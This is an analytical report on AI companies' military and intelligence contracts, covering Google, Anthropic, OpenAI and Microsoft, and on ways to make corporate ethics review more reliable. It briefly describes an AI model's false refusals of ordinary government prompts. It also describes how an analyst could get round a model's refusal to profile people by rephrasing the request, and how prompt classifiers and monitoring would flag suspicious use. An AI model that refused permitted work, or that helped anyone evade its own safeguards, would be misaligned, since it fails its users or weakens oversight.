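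If Bloomberg had not seen the records, the public would have heard nothing, or at most that Google was short of staff. The Pentagon also could not learn from the official reason where Google's limits lay. A company that presents its ethical refusals as staffing decisions avoids a quarrel with a powerful customer, but makes its reviews look less effective than they are.

### A proposal to limit the Pentagon deal

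Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Google knew about this dispute while it was negotiating its own agreement.

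Turner says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, including a standing body to review such contracts, and that experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff for evaluation. Some relatively junior staff looked at it first, but he says the senior staff never got back to him. A few weeks later Google signed with the Pentagon, and Turner learned of the deal from a group chat.

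Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. In 2018 Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner guesses that Dean did not threaten to resign, since the final contract contained no binding limits. Dean left Google in August 2026, but there is no public sign that the deal was the reason.

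This account comes from one participant, who opposed the deal and resigned over it. The policy staff may have assessed the proposal and not told Turner, or may have known that the Pentagon would reject any such terms. Still, Google had a procedure that could stop a particular bid, as in the drone contest, but apparently none that required anyone to answer an employee who wanted to change the terms of a contract covering many future uses.

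### Google's classified deal

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on April 27, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets a customer's own software use them. On the same day, organisers sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter from hundreds of employees asking him to refuse classified work.

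The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google's Pentagon deal covers "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes wording that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that Google has to remove or adjust any safety filter that prevents a lawful use. Bullock thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave somewhat firmer guarantees on surveillance, but cautioned that less of its text was public.

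A Google spokesperson called the deal "a responsible approach to supporting national security" because the company was giving the Pentagon access to its existing models rather than developing special ones for it. The spokesperson also said Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. An internal memo told employees that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said the company had never clearly told staff about the contract, and that many did not know it existed.

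The distinction between general and special-purpose models has some merit. Engineers who build a drone controller know what they are building, while Gemini, Google's main model, mostly does harmless work. The researcher also said that today's large models are too slow and too big to run on a drone. But a general model can do many of the same tasks as a special-purpose one. Turning a commander's spoken order into instructions for a swarm is a language task, and the software doing it could run on the ground. The contract's wording on human oversight might not discourage this, because a person gives the order. Google may therefore have declined to build a system in February and, 75 days later, sold the Pentagon the means to build something similar without asking Google.

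Other companies faced the same two decisions, and they did not divide neatly into strict and lenient ones.

| Company | Drone swarm contest | Classified use for any lawful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Applied, then withdrew after an ethics review | Accepted |
| Anthropic | Applied, but the Pentagon did not select it | Refused |
| OpenAI | Selected | Accepted |
| xAI | Selected | Accepted |

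Anthropic had judged that its entry did not cross its own red lines and would help with developing and testing the technology. Google turned down the project that Anthropic was willing to join, but accepted contract terms that Anthropic rejected. This is not a clean test of whether reviewers agree, because the entries may have differed and the companies were under different commercial pressure. They seem to disagree about what a supplier is responsible for. Google avoided building a weapons system itself but accepted little control over what a customer does with a general tool. Anthropic was willing to work on the weapons technology as long as it could keep limits on the use.

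Microsoft has agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's, according to Nolan. When Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, it could rely on terms of service that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which legal experts told Nolan could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans. If the "any lawful purpose" wording takes precedence over Microsoft's usual terms, the company might find evidence of such surveillance and have no contractual right to stop it.

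## Can a company review uses it cannot see?

When Microsoft investigated its work for the Israeli military, it could at least check its own billing records, because the military was using Microsoft's cloud. A supplier has much less to check in an air-gapped deployment, where the customer runs the software on a network with no outside connection. The supplier can't see what people do with the software or switch it off.

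An ethics board can at least read the protocol for a particular study, and US rules generally require researchers to get approval before changing it. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army or an intelligence agency may have no description of how the model will be used and no promise that the customer will report changes.

### No single use to review

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil, which first offered its staff Google's Gemini for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). A month later, Secretary Pete Hegseth set the goal of giving leading AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military staff, at every level of classification. He did so in a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name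 for the Defense Department. If one person in a thousand used the models for something sensitive, there would be 3,000 such uses that no supplier had judged.

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are hardly more specific. The Intercept, a news site, sued to obtain more than 400 pages of documents on the deals, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The documents are heavily redacted, so the companies may know more than the public does. But a reviewer who had only that phrase would have to judge the customer rather than the use, because the phrase rules out almost nothing the customer might do.

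Secrecy also limits who can take part in a review. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the government cleared it to work on Top Secret projects. Even at a cleared company, staff without their own clearance can't be told the classified facts, and that may rule out most of the lawyers, researchers and human rights specialists who usually sit on its review panel.

### One contract, followed for a year

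In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency asks a company for a language model to summarise reports written by the agency's officers. Summarising reports does not itself involve making decisions, so the company's reviewers approve the contract on condition that an analyst checks each summary against the original.

Six months later, an analyst with 200 reports about a protest movement asks the model to summarize the information on each person named in them. A colleague asks it to list the people who appear most often. By the end of the year, a team is giving the model files on 50,000 people every week and asking it to score each person from 1 to 100. The agency uses the scores to choose whose phones to monitor.

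Nobody had to install new software or sign a new contract. Each request differed only slightly from the one before, and an analyst could honestly describe the scoring as another way of summarising documents.

| Stage | What the supplier can notice on its own cloud | What the supplier can notice on an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| The agency applies | A request for summaries | The same request |
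| Analysts ask about named people | Suspicious prompts, if the contract allows monitoring | Nothing |
| The weekly scoring starts | A jump in volume | Nothing, unless the agency reports it |
| The scoring goes wrong and the agency asks for help | The fault and probably the purpose | The same, if a cleared engineer handles it |
| The agency wants a newer model or a renewal | Whatever the agency says when asked | Whatever the agency says when asked |

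If the agency had been summarising 2,000 reports of 3,000 words each day, the model was processing 6 million words a day. Scoring 50,000 files of 2,000 words every week would add about 14 million words a day, more than tripling the total. The supplier would not know the reason, since the agency might simply have more reports, but it would have good reason to ask.

Monitoring the prompts gives more detail but creates a lot of work. Suppose a large customer sends a million prompts a day, of which 100 help rank people for surveillance. The supplier runs a classifier, software that sorts prompts into acceptable and suspicious. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,090 flagged prompts a day, and about 8% of those would involve surveillance. Many prompts would not reveal whether the people in the files were Americans or whether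 a court had approved the monitoring.

On the air-gapped network, the supplier's first good chance to notice the scoring comes when the agency asks it for something. Hegseth's memo calls for the Pentagon to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and an air-gapped customer needs a fresh copy each time, so the supplier could often ask about current uses. But the supplier would have to rely on the answers, and the official who renews the contract may not know about the scoring or may not be free to mention it.

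The model's training is the only safeguard that goes with it onto the closed network. The model might refuse to score people for surveillance, but an analyst could probably get around the refusal by asking it to sort the files by how often each person travelled or attended a meeting.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's real arrangement with the Pentagon let it see about as little as the supplier in the example could. Judge Rita Lin describes the arrangement among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. A built-in safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the safeguard couldn't block anything. The usage policy that banned certain uses was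 "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see what the military did with the model.

Anthropic did hear about errors in the other direction, or false refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other suppliers to fix the problem. Customers will usually complain about a false refusal but have no reason to report an unacceptable request that succeeded, so a supplier that relies on their feedback will tend to loosen its safeguards over time.

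### "Any lawful use"

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. As Defense One (2026) explained, a use of AI would then need to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

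These terms leave a case-by-case reviewer little to do after the sale. In the invented example, the supplier might discover the scoring and object, but the agency could reply that its lawyers had found it lawful. The supplier's most important decision is therefore whether to sign.

The Pentagon also wanted models that would refuse less. A later version of OpenAI's contract, among the documents The Intercept received, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports conflicting evidence. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause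 was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon's reason is understandable, since a commercial model may refuse to discuss explosives with a soldier who clears mines. But a general demand for fewer refusals would also weaken the one safeguard that still works where the supplier can't see how its model is used.

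### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic collapsed. The excerpt OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring.

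OpenAI relies on more than contract terms to limit how the Pentagon uses its model. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers that check its use. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. The public has only OpenAI's description of these measures, but if they work as described, OpenAI can see more of what the Pentagon does with its model than Anthropic could, even though OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and Anthropic refused it.

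The contract's wording is weaker than OpenAI's list. Under the contract, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that sentence doesn't forbid the use where no rule requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text gives the date January 2023 for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it does so in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control has no date. Whether later changes affect the contract could soon matter, because in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

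On March 2 OpenAI added firmer wording that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of "U.S. persons", a legal category that covers citizens and permanent residents, including with personal data that the government has bought. This closes a gap that worried lawyers who looked at other companies' contracts. But the ban applies to intentional surveillance, so an agency that ranks foreigners and finds Americans in the same files might argue that it hasn't broken the terms.

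According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), won't use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most useful limit for a reviewer, because it requires a new decision when the customer changes, and a supplier can notice a new customer much more easily than a new kind of prompt. However, the published contract wording doesn't include this limit.

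OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, "as with any contract". OpenAI would first have to find the breach and then give up a large customer.

### Anthropic's two refusals

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

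These two restrictions were a short list of banned uses rather than a case-by-case review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A fixed list also made sense because Anthropic couldn't see enough to judge individual operations.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better technology might remove the first objection but not the second, as with two of Microsoft's face recognition refusals.

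On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

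### What the refusal cost

The government uses the supply-chain label to keep out companies that could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Anthropic told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

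A company that turns down a customer normally loses only that customer's money. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the possible penalty was much larger. Reviewers at other AI companies and the managers who can override them will have noticed this.

The refusal seems to have hurt the military less. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael has good reason to present the switch as a success, but Anthropic's refusal evidently did not leave the Pentagon without AI. The limits Anthropic wanted now depend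 on its competitors' contracts.

In June the White House broadened the rule against supplier control. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

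The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because the government has presumably approved any usage limit in a contract it has signed. OpenAI's classifiers may be a harder case, because a supplier that updates one could block prompts that worked the day before.

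### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so two courts heard the challenge.

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had at first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to its models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin found this hard to believe because, days before the label, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Just after the label, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose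 another supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin's point was that those worries would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, but the appeals judges were more willing than Lin to leave the decision to the Pentagon. When they declined to suspend the label in April, they weighed one company's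 financial losses against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the law that the appeals court considered. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

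Anthropic warns in its petition that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

### The government's case

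The government has a strong argument that companies shouldn't decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. Commanders answer to an elected president, while company executives such as Dario Amodei are unelected. Military lawyers can read the classified facts, but a company's reviewers may have only a paragraph from the customer. If each supplier set its own limits, what a soldier could do with AI would depend on which company won the contract.

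A supplier's power to refuse can also put people in danger. If an army relies on a model to sort warnings of incoming missiles, and the supplier switches it off because its staff have come to oppose the war, soldiers may die before the army finds a replacement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a milder version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

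This is a good argument against a hidden off switch but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides agree to in advance. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two bans from the start and could plan around them. Anthropic had no off switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government can also point out that agencies review their own uses of AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) would have required the invented agency to do far more than its supplier. It banned targeting people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free assembly. It classed AI that labelled someone a national security threat as "high impact" if the label could affect their liberty. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions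 and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone who had not helped develop it. Officials could waive some of these steps for up to a year at a time, but each year they had to publish the number of waivers.

An agency's own reviewers could notice the scoring because they work inside the air gap. But Trump's June memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind this framework, along with its associated guidance, and ordered a new policy within 90 days. The June memorandum still forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. Hegseth's January memo also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements not set by statute. The argument that companies can leave review to the agencies is therefore weaker now than it was in 2025.

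### When the law is behind the technology

Amodei replies that a use can be lawful only because nobody imagined it when Congress wrote the law. The invented scoring is an example. An analyst who needed 20 minutes per file would take about 16,700 hours to read 50,000 files, so doing it every week would require more than 400 full-time analysts. Few agencies would assign that many, so the labor required protected most of those 50,000 people even where the law didn't. A model that reads the files instead removes that protection without any change in the rules.

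That is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker one for letting a company fill the gap. Even if Amodei is right about surveillance, the head of another company might use the same power to block something most voters want. Anthropic had a better claim to be heard on autonomous weapons, because it was describing how its own model fails, and it probably knows more about that than military lawyers do.

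*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, presents the views of two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the new rules on autonomous weapons into law. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for emerging technology, agrees that commanders should be accountable, but says this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. He doubts that the public trusts this White House to do so.

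Even with a law, someone would still have to check compliance on the closed network, and the supplier would be no more able to do that than before. But the law would give the supplier's reviewers a firmer rule for deciding whether to sell, and it would bind competitors who would otherwise take contracts the supplier refused.

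## What would make internal review more reliable?

No AI company seems to have published a test of whether a change to its review procedure improved its decisions. Most of the evidence for possible remedies comes from research ethics, grant funding and experiments with language models. The easiest remedies mainly make reviewers more consistent. Overrides and conflicts of interest are harder to fix, because managers would have to give up some control.

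### Written criteria and separate scores

Without written criteria for refusal, two reviewers can agree on what a police force plans to do and still reach opposite decisions because one tolerates more risk. A guide with criteria and scores should make such disagreements less common.

*Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Molloy, 2021) proposes a guide for reviewing AI projects at the Pentagon. Staff would first sort projects by how much harm they could do, with autonomous weapons at the top and routine business software at the bottom. They would then score each project on five risks: unreliability, misuse, biased data, too little realistic training data, and collecting more information than intended. Scoring the last risk might have led a reviewer to ask why an Israeli intelligence unit needed storage for millions of people's phone calls. We can't tell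 from the guide alone whether two reviewers would give the same project the same score.

Precise instructions make language models more consistent. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the benefits to participants in a Japanese research protocol ten times. It listed between three and eight benefits with an ordinary prompt, but the same two every time with detailed instructions on where to look and how to answer. If the instructions left out an important question, however, the model would miss it just as consistently.

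Criteria also have to be hard to skip. Federal regulations set the criteria for US ethics boards, yet in more than half of the recorded reviews that needed to address the balance of risks and benefits, nobody mentioned it. A company could refuse to close a case until the reviewer has written an answer under every heading. That takes a few minutes per case, though applicants will eventually learn which answers score well.

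Reviewers who talk before making up their minds often adopt the opinion of whoever spoke first. A company can avoid this by having them write down their scores separately before they talk. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) shows how much a second reviewer can add. Two ethicists separately reviewed a proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about beauty products aimed at or made by young girls. One raised five issues and the other ten, but only three were on both lists, so the first had missed seven of the twelve issues found and the second had missed two. Some of the twelve were minor, such as the environmental impact of the AI tools.

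The reviewers should still talk afterwards, since one may know something the other doesn't. If the company keeps the original scores, it can calculate kappa on real cases and see how often discussion changes the result.

If a second review took ten hours per case, reviewing Microsoft's roughly 135 custom systems a year would take about 1,350 hours, less than one full-time job. The second reviewer should also talk to the customer, so that the two reviews don't depend on the same file.

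### Planted cases

When reviewers score requests separately, a company can see where they disagree, but it needs planted test cases to find mistakes they all share. It can make one by taking a request that reviewers have already approved and changing a detail that should change the decision. For example, the original might ask to compare prisoners' faces with the prison's own records, and the altered version might add a list of people wanted for questioning. A reviewer who approves both on the same conditions has probably missed the difference.

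*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test of this kind on AI reviewers, using six proposals to a British research funder. AI reviewers that read a proposal section by section caught more of the planted flaws than those that read it once as a whole. A "council" of simulated experts cost more to run and did no better than the single reading. All the systems largely missed flaws in clarity but readily found some other kinds. A company would learn more from a breakdown by type of flaw than from a single miss rate, because it could train reviewers on the types they miss.

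A company can test its reviewers by planting bad requests, but it needs many of them to show that the miss rate is low. Reviewers who caught all 20 of 20 planted requests could still have a miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. They would need to catch about 60 in a row to show that it was below 5%, which would take three years at 20 a year. The company should tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not which requests are fake.

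The company's lawyers may object to such tests because a plaintiff could ask for the results, and a record of reviewers approving obviously bad requests would look terrible in court. But a company that avoids testing for this reason won't know whether its reviews work.

### Can language models do some of the screening?

In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, Zhao (2025) reports that supporters of AI screening hope models will catch errors and omissions in ethics applications and leave people more time for the difficult questions, while critics worry that reviewers will rely too much on the models. An AI company could try such screening more easily than a hospital, since it already has the models and the staff to run them.

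Models are fairly good at spotting issues. Hey and colleagues also gave the beauty-video proposal to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five times each, and all ten reports included the three issues that both ethicists had raised. One ethicist also asked whether the study counted as research on human subjects, but none of the reports did. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* reports that three models could check the participant information sheets from six clinical trials against British standards, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate.

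Judging whether a risk is acceptable is harder for AI models than identifying ethical issues. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a study in which models identified ethical issues in case studies but did less well at assessing risks to participants and the use of placebos. An AI company's reviewers mostly need help with judging risk.

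Models also agree with themselves more than with each other. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, five models answered about 60 medical dilemmas three times each. Individual models gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases. Pairs of different models agreed 79% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.55. A company that used one model as its reviewer would get very consistent answers, but running the model again would reveal few of its mistakes.

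Models do worst when they have to accept or reject. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of using models to judge submissions to an AI conference. The best method achieved a kappa of only 0.112. Under one of the study's two definitions of the right answer, no method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. Human decisions are themselves noisy, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so no model could have matched them closely. But *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models were more generous than human reviewers, especially to weak and middling papers. If the same is true of deployment reviews, models will be most lenient with the requests a company should refuse.

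Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger. Nobody seems to have published a test of them on requests from police forces or armies. A company could run such a test on its own past cases to see whether the model identifies anything important that the reviewers missed.

Until there are good test results, it would be sensible to let a model add questions to a file but not close a case. A false alarm then takes a reviewer a few minutes, and a miss does no harm as long as people read the file as carefully as before. The confidentiality of the files is another obstacle, and Fukataki and colleagues give it as one reason researchers have tested so little of this. For classified requests, the company would need a model on a closed network and an employee with security clearance to read its questions.

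### Outsiders, fixed bans and repeat reviews

Including outside members with votes, as US ethics boards must, could reduce the pressure reviewers face when they all have the same employer, though there is no good evidence that boards with more outsiders make better decisions. Axon's board consisted of outsiders and voted against the Taser drone, but it had no power to stop the company.

A single outsider on a review board rarely casts the deciding vote. Suppose a board of seven decides by majority, and six members are employees who each independently have a 20% chance of voting to refuse a contract. The outsider decides the outcome only when the employees split three to three, which happens about 8% of the time. If two of the seven are outsiders who vote together, they decide about 26% of cases. An outsider may have more influence by asking questions than by voting, because employees can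 outvote an outsider but will find it awkward to leave a good question unanswered. For military work, the outsider would also need a security clearance, which adds cost and delay.

A company can ban the clearest cases outright so that reviewers don't have to decide them. The 2024 framework from the Executive Office of the President, since rescinded, did this for federal agencies. For example, it barred them from using AI to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone.

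A ban works best when people can apply it without guessing at motives. The same framework banned tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of legal rights. An agency that scored protesters on their travel as well as their attendance at marches could argue that it wasn't tracking them "solely" for protesting. Fixed bans do stop some uses that most people would accept, and managers can delete them, as Google did in 2025. But Google's deletion was public, whereas reviewers can become more lenient case by case without anyone noticing.

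Repeat review deals with approved uses that change. The 2024 framework required agencies to review each high-impact use periodically and to reassess any waiver when conditions changed significantly. Microsoft has promised something similar for national security work. But the workload grows quickly. If a company approves 100 sensitive contracts a year, each lasting five years, and reviews them all annually, it will eventually have 400 repeat reviews a year in addition to 100 initial ones. US regulators faced the same problem with ethics boards and dropped yearly re-review for most minimal-risk studies.

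A company could instead review a contract again when it observes a change, such as a new office using the system, a jump in volume, a much more capable model or the start of a war. It would still need to review its other contracts occasionally, because it may not be able to observe the change that matters.

Publishing the number of refusals and overrides takes little effort and would show whether managers listen to reviewers. But managers who dislike the number could press reviewers to write "approve with changes" instead of "refuse". This pressure would be harder to hide if someone outside the reviewers' chain of command read a sample of files each year.

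### Alex Turner's framework

The most detailed proposal comes from Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who tried to limit Google's Pentagon deal. In 2026 he published a framework of two standards for an unnamed "Company" that sells AI to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces.

The standard on force bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must be identifiable and form an independent judgment. A system does not meet the standard if it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to assess, even if an officer formally approves each one. An officer who had to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each. The standard covers weapons that only injure or incapacitate, but exempts automatic defences against incoming missiles.

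The standard on profiling bars the company's AI from scoring or profiling people from bulk data unless specific facts already connect each person to an investigation, or they are known parties to an armed conflict. It applies to data the government bought as well as data it collected. People in the United States, and Americans anywhere, get stronger protection: a judge must approve analysis of an individual. There are exceptions abroad, mainly in war zones. The hypothetical agency that scored 50,000 people a week would clearly break this standard, even if all of them were foreigners. OpenAI's published ban on surveillance covers only "U.S. persons".

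A review body of seven applies the standards. Four members come from AI research, two from public sector teams, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. The two public sector members cannot judge their own teams' deals. Members get at least a fifth of their working time for the job, and at least four full-time staff support them. Together that is equivalent to between five and six full-time people, who would cost less than 2% of a $200 million contract even at an assumed $500,000 each.

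Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling need a review before anyone signs. A member of the review body from AI research decides which contracts those are, so a sales team can't avoid review by describing its contract as harmless. The body has ten business days from when it receives all the documents it needs, and it can extend this by ten more. The maximum of 28 calendar days is close to the 29 days that British ethics committees took to review commercially sponsored studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). If the body misses the deadline, the contract can go ahead.

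The body can't block a contract. If it finds that one breaks a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to go ahead, and they must explain why in writing. All the company's AI staff get a yearly report of how often this happened. They can also ask about the status of any project they work on, and if managers overrode a finding, the company can't require them to keep working on that project. Managers who override a finding could therefore lose some of their engineers, which may deter them more than the report does.

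Turner also limits where the models can run:

| Where the model runs | What the company can do after the sale | Uses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor, update and suspend the service | Any that meet both standards |
| The customer's site, with a connection to the company | The same, as long as the customer keeps the connection open | Any that meet both standards |
| An air-gapped network | Refuse to renew a 12-month licence | Low-risk tasks such as logistics and translation, with models built for one task |

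The air-gapped rule is the best part of the framework because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing what happens on the closed network. A model that can only predict when a truck needs repairs is hard to turn into a surveillance tool. Turner accepts that a customer with a copy of the model might restore abilities the company had removed, and aims to make doing so more trouble than it is worth.

### Testing the framework on real cases

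The framework would have missed much of Microsoft's work for Unit 8200. It excludes ordinary cloud storage, which was the main service the unit used. It allows speech-to-text and translation even on closed networks. It bars surveillance of individuals on those networks, but a customer could request a translation tool without saying whose calls they will translate.

Google's drone entry would probably have passed too, because the framework exempts research on autonomous systems that doesn't involve real attacks. Google's own reviewers seem to have been stricter in that case. The framework would have made the most difference to Google's classified deal, which let the Pentagon use a general model for any lawful purpose.

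The review body's most obvious weakness is that management appoints the reviewers. The chief scientist picks all seven and can remove any of them by giving the others a written explanation. If the chief scientist left, as Google's did in August, the body's chair would take over the chief scientist's powers. But a chief executive who wanted a weaker body could change its mandate with 30 days' notice to staff.

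The body can send a disputed finding to the company's board of directors, but its voting rules make some findings hard to reach. A finding on profiling needs six of the seven votes, so the two public sector members could block it together. If both had to step aside because their own teams had made the deal, only five members would remain, and under a literal reading of the rule no profiling finding could pass. A finding on force needs five votes, so the other five members could reach one without them. Turner says he included some less important provisions, including escalation to the board, so that he could give them up in negotiation.

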